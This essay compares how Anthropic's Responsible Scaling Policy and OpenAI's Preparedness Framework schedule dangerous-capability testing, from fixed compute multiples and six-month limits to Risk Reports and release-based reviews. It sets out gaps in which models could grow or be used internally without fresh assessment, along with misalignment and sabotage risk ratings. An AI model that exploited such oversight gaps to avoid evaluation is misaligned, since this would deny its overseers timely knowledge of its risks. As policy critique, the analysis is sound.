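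One footnote provides a partial substitute for the buffer. If an assessment shows that a model is just below a threshold, the officer may limit further training to less than the default fourfold increase until ASL-3 safeguards are in place. Suppose a model would cross the threshold at a certain level of effective compute and is now at 90% of that level. Without such a limit, it could reach 3.6 times that level before the increase in compute required another assessment. The officer could instead allow an increase of, say, 5%.

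The decision to set a lower limit is left to one person, the officer, who "may choose" to do so. To do that, the officer would need to know how close the model was to the threshold, but Anthropic had just explained that it could not confidently convert test results into such distances. On the day version 2.0 came out, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, was taking over the post.

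### The dispute over "routinely"

The six-month limit takes effect only when someone checks whether it has passed. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" and "as needed", but set no fixed interval. Stein-Perlman objected that this was weaker than committing to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

The Anthropic employee found the objection contradictory. As the employee understood the policy, it already required a comprehensive assessment at least every six months, which was what Stein-Perlman was asking for.

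Stein-Perlman answered with an example in which "routinely" means at least once every two months. Anthropic might do a preliminary assessment 5.5 months after the last comprehensive one, find that six months have not yet passed, and check again at 7.5 months. It would have followed the procedure and still gone well over six months without a comprehensive assessment. If testing took another month, finished assessments would be 8.5 months apart, enough time for about twelvefold growth at the 35-fold annual rate.

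Another commenter pointed out that the 2023 policy seemed to require Anthropic to *finish* each round of tests within three months of finishing the last, which is awkward when nobody knows how long a round will take. The commenter presumed that this requirement had caused the three-day overrun, and thought the new clause was meant to set when the tests *start*. On that reading, too, finished assessments can be more than six months apart. The commenter called the loose word "routinely" an unfortunate side effect of the drafting.

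Stein-Perlman accepted that Anthropic surely intended a maximum of six months. He mainly complained that he could not report a clear commitment when he compared companies. He also wanted the policy to pass what he called the LeCun test, after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who is sceptical of catastrophic risk. A policy passes if it would still be sufficient at other AI companies, whatever their leaders think of the danger. Unclear deadlines do little harm at a company that wants to test often, but a company that wants to delay can use them to do so.

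His example seems to settle the narrow question, because a company could follow the written procedure and still miss the six-month mark. Stein-Perlman invited the employee to state outright that Anthropic would do a comprehensive assessment at least every six months until it updated the policy. That statement would have fixed the problem, but Anthropic revised the policy twice in the following year and kept "routinely" both times.

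Other parts of the policy offer limited help. Where the text is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgement of the officer or the chief executive and aims to clarify the point in the next update. It also promised to have an outside reviewer check about once a year whether it had kept its main procedural commitments. A reviewer who had the dates could find a missed assessment, but would first need to know what "routinely" required.

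Stein-Perlman was less worried about the six-month interval itself, which he thought was fine for the time being. As models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up, he would want a company to test the final model before release rather than rely on results up to six months old. He acknowledged that such tests delay a release, which gives the company a reason to rush them.

### How Anthropic applied the clause

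Anthropic applied the clause most clearly when it decided that Claude Opus 4.1 was not due for a comprehensive assessment. The model came out in August 2025, less than three months after Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* restates the definition of "notably more capable" and reports that the new model met neither criterion relative to Opus 4. The policy therefore did not require new evaluations, but Anthropic ran automated tests voluntarily.

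Anyone can check that six months had not passed since the release of Opus 4, because that doesn't depend on what Anthropic did internally. But readers have to take Anthropic's word that effective compute had grown less than fourfold. The company didn't give the multiple, which could have been 1.2 or 3.8, for example.

Opus 4.1 did improve somewhat at coding, a relevant skill. Windsurf, a software development platform, reported a gain of one standard deviation over Opus 4 on its benchmark for junior developers, according to thezvi's *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*. A result from one company's benchmark can't be converted into effective compute, but it shows the kind of change that Anthropic could treat as less than notable, much as it had with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the year before.

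The blogger thezvi concluded that the testing and the system card had been optional. He was right about the testing, but the system card is less clear, because the policy's basic standard for releasing models calls for a published card for every "significant" new model. Anthropic again decides whether an incremental upgrade is significant.

Opus 4.1 did not have a comprehensive assessment, so the next model's growth and the six-month period both still counted from Opus 4.

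Anthropic did run the policy's tests for its larger releases. It described its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, as pre-deployment work "in line with the commitments" in the policy. It used firmer language for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, writing in the system card's abstract that the policy had "mandated" the evaluations. Three months later, it used the same word for the dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

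These phrases don't specify why Anthropic tested the models. The policy could require a test because of fourfold growth, the passage of six months or the officer's discretion. In some cases the dates narrow down the reason. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, so the six-month criterion could not yet have applied if Anthropic counted from its assessment of Opus 4.5. Similarly, it had assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet earlier in the same year as Opus 4. That leaves fourfold growth or a decision by the officer, unless Anthropic was using "mandated" loosely for any test that the policy describes.

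Anthropic tested its main releases more often than the time clause alone would have required, and did so when Stein-Perlman thought testing would matter most. The timing seems to have depended more on the release schedule than on elapsed time. An outsider could check the clause much more easily if each system card included a line giving the date of the last comprehensive assessment and the estimated multiple since then.

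### No shorter interval under ASL-3

Anthropic did not change the interval in either of its 2025 revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the threshold for automated AI research into two levels. It kept the wording of the fourfold and six-month criteria, and of the footnotes on effective compute and on the officer's power to limit training.

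Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) on 14 May, shortly before it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The changelog lists one change, which narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security has to guard against. Anthropic published no further version until February 2026, so it activated ASL-3 protections without shortening the testing interval, although in 2023 it had suggested that higher safety levels might call for testing at every twofold increase.

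If anything, activating the ASL-3 measures removed two limits that were stricter than fourfold. The officer's power to hold training below a fourfold increase lasts only "until ASL-3 measures are in place". Separately, while a model needs ASL-3 security that Anthropic has not yet provided, the company may not train another model of comparable or greater capability, which it defines as 1x or more in effective compute, and must pause any training run that reaches that point. This restriction also ends once the security is in place.

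Stronger safeguards give a company some reason to be less strict about growth, because they reduce the harm a model can do, but ASL-3 covers the dangers at that level and not those at the next thresholds. Anthropic also activated the protections for Opus 4 as a precaution. In a footnote to its policy, it had anticipated a long period in which it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, even though the model was not demonstrably close to it. A company that is this unsure about its models' capabilities has more reason to test them often.

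On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold for automated AI research, which is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Anthropic responded by adding a commitment without changing the interval. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. This promise doesn't specify a multiple or a number of months, and Anthropic decides what "clearly" means. It published the report on Opus 4.6 two weeks before version 3.0 of the policy took effect.

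## Anthropic in 2026: a Risk Report every three to six months

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months but sets no interval between tests. The report is a public account of the catastrophic risks of Anthropic's models taken together. If a much more capable or riskier model appears between two reports, Anthropic also has to publish a separate analysis of that model.

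### The rule in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the timing in one sentence: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." The word "will" makes this as firm a commitment as the one in 2023. The six-month limit is the one that matters for safety, since an early report harms nobody. The sentence doesn't specify a starting point, but it most naturally means six months from one publication to the next.

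Each report covers every model that is publicly available on the day of publication. It also covers any internal model that Anthropic determines could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The relevant risks are those behind the policy's capability thresholds: chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily, and automated research. The report must include any internal model that Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

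Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model. It publishes a system card, a document about that model's capabilities and safety. Version 3.0 adds two duties for the time between reports:

- When Anthropic releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than any in the latest Risk Report, it will publish a discussion of how the model affects that report's analysis.
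- Within 30 days of determining that an internal model falls within the scope of Risk Reports, it will publish the same kind of discussion.

### What became of the fourfold limit

Neither version 3.0 nor any later version requires a test when effective compute grows by a set multiple. Version 3.0 mentions the fourfold limit only in its changelog entry for 2024. A footnote in later versions gives growth figures, but only to illustrate the threshold for automated research.

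Anthropic also dropped the preliminary assessment and any requirement to test models during training. The timing rules apply only to models that Anthropic has deployed, publicly or internally, so a partly trained model that nobody is using yet can grow by any factor without Anthropic having to test it or report on it.

Anthropic still has to do some testing to comply with the policy. A Risk Report must include capability and alignment evaluations, and their results, for each model it covers. The Responsible Scaling Officer is also responsible for approving relevant development and deployment decisions on the basis of risk assessments. But Anthropic sets no limit on how old the test results may be, so it could cite the same test of the same model in two reports six months apart and comply both times.

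The new rule limits the time between public reports on what Anthropic knows, whereas the old clause limited how much a model could grow, or how long it could go, before Anthropic examined it again. A company that publishes twice a year could test every week or only just before each report.

Like the old time clause, the new rule doesn't shorten the interval when AI research speeds up. Anthropic counts a doubling in the rate of AI progress as crossing its threshold for automated research if AI is plausibly a substantial cause, so the policy has to handle such speedups well. For that, it relies on the analyses between reports.

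### Changes from version 3.1 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026 and kept the three-to-six-month interval each time. The revisions changed which models count and what Anthropic compares them with.

In version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2 April, an internal model is in scope for a Risk Report if it could pose significant risks beyond those of models in a prior report. Version 3.0 used public models for the comparison. The new comparison is stricter if Anthropic has released a powerful model since the last report. An internal model about as risky as that release would have been out of scope under version 3.0, but is now in scope because the last report covered neither model. The new comparison is looser if the last report already covered a powerful internal model, since a second one like it is no longer in scope. Even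 the first could be left out of the next report, because its risks have already been covered. The changelog doesn't list this change, though it mentions "minor edits for style or clarity".

Version 3.2, from 29 April, did not change the timing of reports. It required regular briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, without saying how often, and let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report.

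On 26 May, in version 3.3, Anthropic changed its rules for off-cycle updates, its term for analyses between reports. According to the changelog, this version "refines our approach" to them. Version 3.4 includes the revised rules and lists no further changes to them.

Anthropic used to compare a new public model with the models in the most recent Risk Report. It now compares the new model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card. Suppose a Risk Report covers model A. Anthropic then releases B, which is significantly more capable, and analyses it in a system card. A month later it releases C, which is slightly better than B. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would have had to discuss C because it is far more capable than A, but it no longer has to because C is close to B in capability.

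This is looser, though probably not by much. Anthropic can move the baseline only by publishing an analysis, so readers will always have an analysis of a model not far behind the latest release. But many small steps could add up to a large one without triggering an update, which the 2024 clause prevented by measuring growth from the last comprehensive assessment. The wording also leaves a gap. A model joins the baseline if Anthropic has analysed its risks from weapons, misalignment *or* automated research, so read literally, an analysis of one of these is enough.

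The requirements loosened more for internal models. Anthropic must now publish an off-cycle update only for risks from misalignment or automated research, so an unreleased model with new biological capabilities doesn't trigger one. The special provision for models doing fully autonomous research still applies to Risk Reports but no longer to the 30-day requirement. The new text is stricter in one respect, since Anthropic must publish an analysis of the model's own risks, whereas previously it had to discuss how the model affected an older report.

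Version 3.4, from 8 July, allows a Risk Report to describe the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said it wants the reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months, which is easier if staff don't have to add recent developments at short notice. That reason is sensible, but the change loosens the rule. A model released the day after a coverage date might first appear in a Risk Report about seven months later. The report for that coverage date could come out 30 days after it, and the next one six months after that.

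### A model that staff begin to use between reports

Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 1 March, finishes training a new model a month later, and lets its staff start using it on 1 April. The next report is due by 1 September. Under version 3.4, the timing rules work out as follows:

| Event | What Anthropic owes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| During training, the model passes four times the effective compute of the last tested model | Nothing | None |
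| Staff start using the model on 1 April | Nothing yet | None |
| On 20 April Anthropic determines that its misalignment or automated-research risks significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed | A published analysis of the model | 20 May |
| Anthropic releases the model on 1 June and determines that it is significantly more capable than every model it has publicly analysed | A published analysis, unless it has already published one | On release |
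| On the next report's coverage date, the model is public, or is internal and in scope | Evaluation results and a risk assessment in the Risk Report | 1 September |

The 30 days start at the determination, not at the first use of the model. Anthropic sets no deadline for that determination, so the 30 days could start on 1 April or in August. If Anthropic concludes that the model adds no significant risk, it does not have to produce a separate analysis. It could also leave the model out of the September report, unless the model is public by then or does large-scale autonomous research.

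Under version 2.2, once a model had grown fourfold, Anthropic had to comprehensively assess whether it was dangerous, even if no one thought it was. Now the 30-day duty applies only if Anthropic suspects a significant increase in risk, and the policy doesn't specify which tests should raise that suspicion.

Something similar happened in the summer of 2026. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic had developed two successors to Claude Mythos 5, and its staff made heavy use of the more capable one, called Model 2. Anthropic described Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement", but a smaller leap than the earlier Mythos Preview. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

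Anthropic's obligation to publish an analysis within 30 days depends on whether, and when, it judged the extra risk from this to be significant. A gain of 12.5 percentage points on a test of automated research could support either judgment. Anthropic covered Model 2 in its August Risk Report, which also has a section on a review process before internal deployment. The timing rules don't require such a review, but it would be a natural point to decide whether the extra risk is significant.

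### The Risk Reports published so far

Anthropic had published two Risk Reports by October 2026. It described the first as part of implementing version 3 of the policy, and version 3.0 linked to it. The second came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR reviewed a different section of each report. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, covers the August report.

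| Risk Report | Published | Models covered as of | METR's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | February 2026 | Date of publication | 8 May 2026 |
| Second | 14 August 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 20 October 2026 |

The gap between the reports was 171 days, counting from 24 February, when version 3.0 took effect. Anthropic met the six-month limit with about ten days to spare. If the next six months are counted the same way, the third report is due by 14 February 2027.

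The second report was also the first to use the new coverage date. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, after the coverage date but before the report was published. Version 3.0 would have required the August report to cover Opus 5, but version 3.4 did not. The omission made little practical difference, because Anthropic assessed Opus 5 in the model's system card and found that its chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5.

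A report can go out of date well within six months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, and describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Anthropic's previous best model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the February report makes claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so its conclusions do not extend to Mythos Preview. Anthropic covered Mythos Preview in a separate off-cycle risk report, so readers did not have to wait until August. That report examined whether the model might take harmful actions on its own.

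Outside reviews also take up much of the interval. METR published each of its two reviews about ten weeks after the report it covered. If Anthropic moved to a three-month cycle, the next report would be nearly due by then. Under its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report, but a full outside review is required only in certain cases.

Periodic reports have an advantage over tests run only when there is a new model. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In a September system card, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A compute clause would not have prompted this reassessment, because only growth in compute triggers it.

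The August report also disclosed that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors rated models' answers. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reported that this affected about 50,000 contractors and nearly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later used another model to search the exchanges. The model flagged 1,197, and manual checks found no clearly malicious use. Anthropic still raised its rating of chemical and biological risk, partly because the failure made it seem more likely that others remained undiscovered.

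Anthropic disclosed this failure in the Risk Report about four months after it ended. No rule required earlier disclosure, because off-cycle updates are about new models and the policy leaves departures from described safeguards mostly to the next Risk Report. The failure also weakens the case for leaving biological risk out of the 30-day duty for internal models, because it shows that a model can reach people outside the company before its public release. Many of the subcontractors who supplied the contractors could not have screened out even an unsophisticated malicious applicant.

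### The reasons for the rewrite and the objections to it

In its changelog, Anthropic calls version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" but doesn't list what changed. Nor does it explain in the policy why it removed the fourfold limit. In the policy's introduction, Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer pauses to put safeguards in place while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It therefore separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

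That argument is about costly safeguards and pauses, and it is weaker when applied to testing. Anthropic designed its first interval so that training could continue while the tests ran. A company can track effective compute and test at every fourfold increase without falling far behind its rivals, though the tests take staff time.

A more relevant reason is that Anthropic no longer thinks it can specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It prefers to require a strong argument for safety, based on the best evidence available at the time. Writing such an argument takes longer than collecting test scores, which favours a slower schedule. In 2024, Anthropic similarly gave up the three-month limit to allow more thorough tests.

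The slower schedule may not have produced thorough work. METR did not think the February section on automated research adequately supported its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. However, this criticism covers only one section of a first attempt. The August review is also limited evidence, because Jurkovic and colleagues called it relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication, although it made no redactions.

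The broadest objection is that Anthropic should not have replaced fixed commitments with flexible ones. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change from version 2.2 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He paid less attention than usual to the new policy's exact wording because he considered flexibility its basic design principle. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the rewrite in a personal capacity. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have got a different impression.

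A commenter on Karnofsky's post answered that Anthropic employees had helped create that impression. The commenter said that in almost every conversation they had with employees about the policy, the employees called it an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky's reply is correct about the text, since every version allowed for amendment, but it doesn't help someone who had relied on what the staff said.

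thezvi objected to the month between the coverage date and publication. He would have been content with it a year earlier, but by August 2026 it seemed to him "quite a while". The schedule's missing link to growth is a more serious problem. Off-cycle updates partly make up for it, and in one way they improve on the old clause, because they depend directly on capability and risk rather than on effective compute, which is only a proxy. But Anthropic puts no number on "significantly" and decides when it applies.

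GovAI considered Risk Reports valuable for transparency, though they still rely largely on self-reporting. It worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance it thought being honest about constraints was better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. That is a good reason to drop a promise to pause, which might have become very hard to keep, but a weaker reason to drop the testing interval, which Anthropic had reported missing only once, by three days. Effective compute may have become too hard to measure, but Anthropic had reserved the right in version 2.0 to switch to a similar metric, and version 3.0 doesn't include one.

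## OpenAI: from every twofold increase to no stated number

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, the smallest multiple of the three companies. It removed this clause in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic removed its own. Since then, OpenAI has tied most of its testing to releases. In the autumn of 2026 it began to introduce safety reviews for training runs as well, but it has not replaced the multiple with another number.

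### The twofold clause

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to run its evaluations "continually", meaning often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability before, during and after training. It added that this "would include whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough."

The general duty is to catch any non-trivial change in capability, and the doubling is one example of when it applies and the only part with a number. A model that had grown by only 50% could still be due for tests if it had gained a new capability. The general duty is hard to check, even for OpenAI, because the company has to know that a capability has changed before it knows that a test is due.

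A forum post from the time, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, summarised the clause as calling for tests "at least every 2x increase" in effective training compute. That is probably what OpenAI meant, but the company didn't say where the increase is measured from. A model trained with eight times its predecessor's effective compute would need several rounds of tests during training if the increase is measured from the last test, but perhaps only one, after the first doubling, if it is measured from the predecessor.

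The second trigger, a major algorithmic breakthrough, partly overlaps with the first. Effective compute already includes gains from better algorithms, so a method that more than halves the computation needed would count as a doubling anyway. The separate trigger matters for breakthroughs that a measure of effective compute might miss, such as reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI did not define "major" or say who would decide what qualifies.

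OpenAI also did not define effective compute, whereas Anthropic had at least given an example of how to estimate it. In OpenAI's framework, one sign of Critical autonomy, the highest risk level for models that act on their own, is that a model finds and validates a twofold improvement in compute efficiency without human help. Such a model could double effective compute by itself, so tests might come due each time it found an improvement of that size.

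*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early response, considered OpenAI's twofold interval safer than Anthropic's fourfold one, but called OpenAI's approach wiser only "if they're able to stick to it". It cites evidence that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. A change in risk over a threefold increase or less is therefore conceivable, and it could begin and end between two tests that are fourfold apart. With a twofold interval, at least one test would fall in the middle. The cited evidence doesn't quite show that the shorter interval is needed, since a fourfold rule would also have put a test within the fivefold increase. But nobody knows how fast the next such ability will emerge, so a shorter interval is a natural precaution.

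### Tests before and after safeguards

OpenAI planned to test for four dangers: cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, persuasion, and autonomous action. It would rate a model low, medium, high or critical for each danger, once without safeguards (the pre-mitigation rating) and once with them (the post-mitigation rating). For the pre-mitigation rating, testers would use tailored prompts and versions of the model fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse to see the worst case they knew of. They would run the same evaluations for the post-mitigation rating.

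OpenAI entered both ratings on a scorecard, which it promised to update frequently. The ratings had consequences:

| Rating on the scorecard | What OpenAI promised |
|---|---|
| High or critical before safeguards, or forecast to be | Security hardened against theft of the model by the time it reaches that level |
| High or critical after safeguards | No deployment |
| Critical after safeguards | No further development, except work that makes the model safer |

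Read strictly, the clause required only pre-mitigation tests at each doubling. It appears in the passage on pre-mitigation risk, and OpenAI gave no timing for post-mitigation tests. This makes sense because a model in the middle of training may not have any safeguards to test yet. The forum post took the clause to cover both kinds of test, which is a fair reading because the framework describes them as the same evaluations on different versions of the model.

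OpenAI illustrated the process with two invented cases. In the first, a newly trained model rates high in persuasion. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff that advises the company's leaders, accepts the evidence. OpenAI then holds the model back until safeguards bring the rating down to medium, and it keeps testing the model with and without the safeguards for the rest of development.

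In the second case, the testers discover a much better prompting technique. Their new estimates suggest that a model still in training will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. The group fast-tracks the case, and OpenAI stops developing the model until it has sufficient safeguards. This response is triggered by the new forecast and does not depend on a doubling.

### Monthly reports and forecasts

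The beta framework sets no time limit for retesting models. It does call for a monthly report, in which the Preparedness team (the staff who ran the tests) would tell the advisory group, the leadership and the board about new evidence and forecasts. Any of the recipients could change how often the report came. In its second hypothetical scenario, OpenAI also referred to "regular monthly evaluations", which would be more frequent than Anthropic's three months. But OpenAI committed only to the report, so the team could have met the commitment in a given month by revising its forecasts without running new tests.

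This arrangement might have caught post-training enhancements better than a time clause, because the team had to look at observed misuse and new techniques every month rather than just repeat its tests. But it also depended more on the team's judgement and on how much attention its readers gave to a routine document.

OpenAI set no numerical safety buffer either. It relied on forecasts to give it time, and planned research on how dangerous capabilities grow with scale. A good forecast is more useful than a fixed buffer because it can allow for faster progress in some areas than in others, but OpenAI did not describe a forecasting method or say how much error it would tolerate. A model that tested just below the high level could almost double in effective compute before the clause required another test, and the framework gives no way to determine whether that increase is too large.

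Some readers wanted a larger safety margin. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argued that testers can't find every capability that people on the internet will discover after release, so a company has to allow for this when it sets its thresholds. The forum post at first praised the framework, then mostly retracted the praise and expressed hope that OpenAI would lower its thresholds. Testing at every doubling doesn't help if the thresholds are so high that a dangerous model falls below them.

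### What OpenAI published before April 2025

By April 2025 OpenAI had published findings under the framework for six releases: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. The company did not mention a test prompted by a doubling in either of its documents from that month.

OpenAI may have run such tests without publishing the results. It had promised to make its reports and decisions visible to the board and within the company, but it had not promised to publish the scorecard, so a launch without a published scorecard would not have broken the framework. Outsiders also could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping to its interval without knowing the effective compute of each model and the dates of tests during training.

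The list includes Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and deep research, an agent that searches for sources and writes reports. Their abilities come largely from tools and further training, which a measure based on pretraining would largely miss. OpenAI tested them, which suggests it was already deciding when to test based on what it was about to launch, roughly the rule it later wrote down.

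The framework's limits on deployment and development had also gone largely unused. In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It deleted the low and medium ratings, saying they had played no operational part in its work. OpenAI therefore dropped the twofold clause before it had to show how it would respond to a worrying result from a test at a doubling.

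### A removal missing from the change log

Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, no longer mentions effective compute or sets a multiple of it. It also drops the trigger for algorithmic breakthroughs and the monthly report. OpenAI kept one general deadline, which is to review the framework, "and potentially update" it, at least once a year. This deadline applies to the document, not to the models.

OpenAI did not announce the removal. None of the twelve entries in the change log concerns how often the company tests. OpenAI introduced them as "key changes", so it did not claim that the list was complete, but the list does include smaller changes, such as giving safety drills a lower priority. The company's blog post about the new version does not mention the removal either.

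OpenAI does explain in the change log why it ended the post-mitigation rating. It called re-running capability tests on a model with safeguards a "flawed approach" and replaced this with an assessment of each safeguard. The criticism seems right, because a low score from a model that refuses to answer is poor evidence of how easily a determined user could get round the refusals. OpenAI now records a model's abilities in a Capabilities Report (formerly the scorecard) and its protections in a separate Safeguards Report.

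### What decides when OpenAI tests now

Under version 2, testing depends on deployment. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks of that threshold. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally
- any agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only its own staff use
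- any significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable
- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with unexpectedly large gains in capability

The first example is clear, and outsiders can check it, because OpenAI should have new results whenever it releases a frontier model. The other examples require a judgement about capability before the tests that would measure it. This is most awkward for small updates, because companies usually discover unexpected gains through testing. OpenAI also gives no baseline for small updates, so ten in a row could each look minor next to the one before. Anthropic had avoided this problem in 2024 by measuring growth from the last comprehensive assessment.

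Where a model is unclear, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers it.

OpenAI's framework no longer makes testing during training the default. The beta framework said OpenAI would periodically evaluate training runs, for example by testing checkpoints (saved copies of an unfinished model). Now OpenAI says it will select a checkpoint for testing if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. The accuracy of those forecasts matters a lot because OpenAI requires safeguards *during development* for a model that reaches the Critical level, and it can apply that rule in time only if it recognises such a model during training.

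The two versions compare as follows:

| Event | Beta framework, 2023 | Version 2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute more than doubles during training | Tests without safeguards | No tests, unless forecasts point to a severe risk during development |
| OpenAI makes a major algorithmic breakthrough | Tests without safeguards | No tests until a covered deployment uses it, with the same exception |
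| OpenAI prepares to release a new frontier model | Tests with and without safeguards | Automated tests and a Capabilities Report |
| OpenAI lets customers fine-tune an existing model | Tests if capability changes by a non-trivial amount | Tests if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply |
| Somebody finds a better way of prompting a released model | A revised forecast in the monthly report, and tests if the change is non-trivial | OpenAI reassesses its evaluations "as needed" |
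| A month passes | A report to the advisory group, leadership and board | Nothing |

### Automated tests and deep dives

Every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. They measure proxies for a dangerous capability, and each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the actual capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in the Capabilities Report. The group can decide that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a deep dive.

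A deep dive, the slow kind of test, can involve experts who attack the model, studies in a biology laboratory or an assessment by an outside organisation. OpenAI calls for "periodic" deep dives but doesn't say how often. The advisory group keeps its discretion even when a model's automated results suggest that it is close to Critical.

OpenAI has no equivalent of Anthropic's six-month criterion, which called for a full round even if the quick check found nothing. If a model improves mainly at something the automated tests do not cover, its scores will hardly change, and the advisory group may recommend no further action. The same could happen with the next model, and the schedule would not require anyone to look more closely.

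If OpenAI does not change a model after release, version 2 sets no expiry date for the model's test results and no date for retesting it. One would expect an expiry date, or at least a retest date, because OpenAI treats the result of any one attempt at elicitation as a lower bound.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI explained why it wanted more automated tests, but not why it dropped the number. It said that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often and with less training, which is also a decent reason to drop the twofold clause. If a company can make a model much more capable without much more training, a doubling of effective compute is a poor signal of when capabilities have changed. Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 support this. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi read the company's chart as showing little difference in pretraining between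 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. A doubling clause based on pretraining would have triggered few, if any, reassessments for most of the period in which models learned to reason and to act as agents.

The compute clause would not have stayed inactive, though. thezvi also found that pretraining had been improving again since GPT-5.3, with a huge leap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. So OpenAI removed the clause near the end of the period when it mattered least. The company could have kept it alongside the new rule for releases without adding any burden while pretraining stood still. Breakthroughs also triggered the clause, and it is hard to think of a better candidate than reasoning models.

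The first models launched under version 2 were o-series reasoning models, which OpenAI trains with large-scale reinforcement learning. The main advantage of a release-based rule is that it covers such models without any argument about how to count the computation. Its weakness is that the tests can come after staff have been using a model for months or after somebody has had the chance to steal it.

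### The critics of version 2

The news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) described the heavier use of automated tests as a way to speed up product development. OpenAI said that it had not abandoned human testing, but the framework doesn't specify how much of it each model will get. Neither version of the framework sets a minimum length for a round of tests, so the time available depends on the launch date and on whether the advisory group is willing to delay the launch.

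Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that the new framework no longer requires tests of fine-tuned models, according to TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, which relays an article in Fortune. He accused OpenAI of quietly reducing its safety commitments, but also called the update a considerable and welcome effort.

The texts support him on the main point. In 2023 OpenAI said that it would test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Version 2 calls for testing a model that seldom refuses, with the best available scaffolding, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to add if OpenAI plans to release the weights, because testers should have the same access as a likely attacker. That works for ordinary users of ChatGPT, but someone who stole the weights could fine-tune them even if OpenAI had never planned to release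 them. Tests with weaker elicitation also detect dangerous capabilities later, which adds to the delay from a longer interval between tests.

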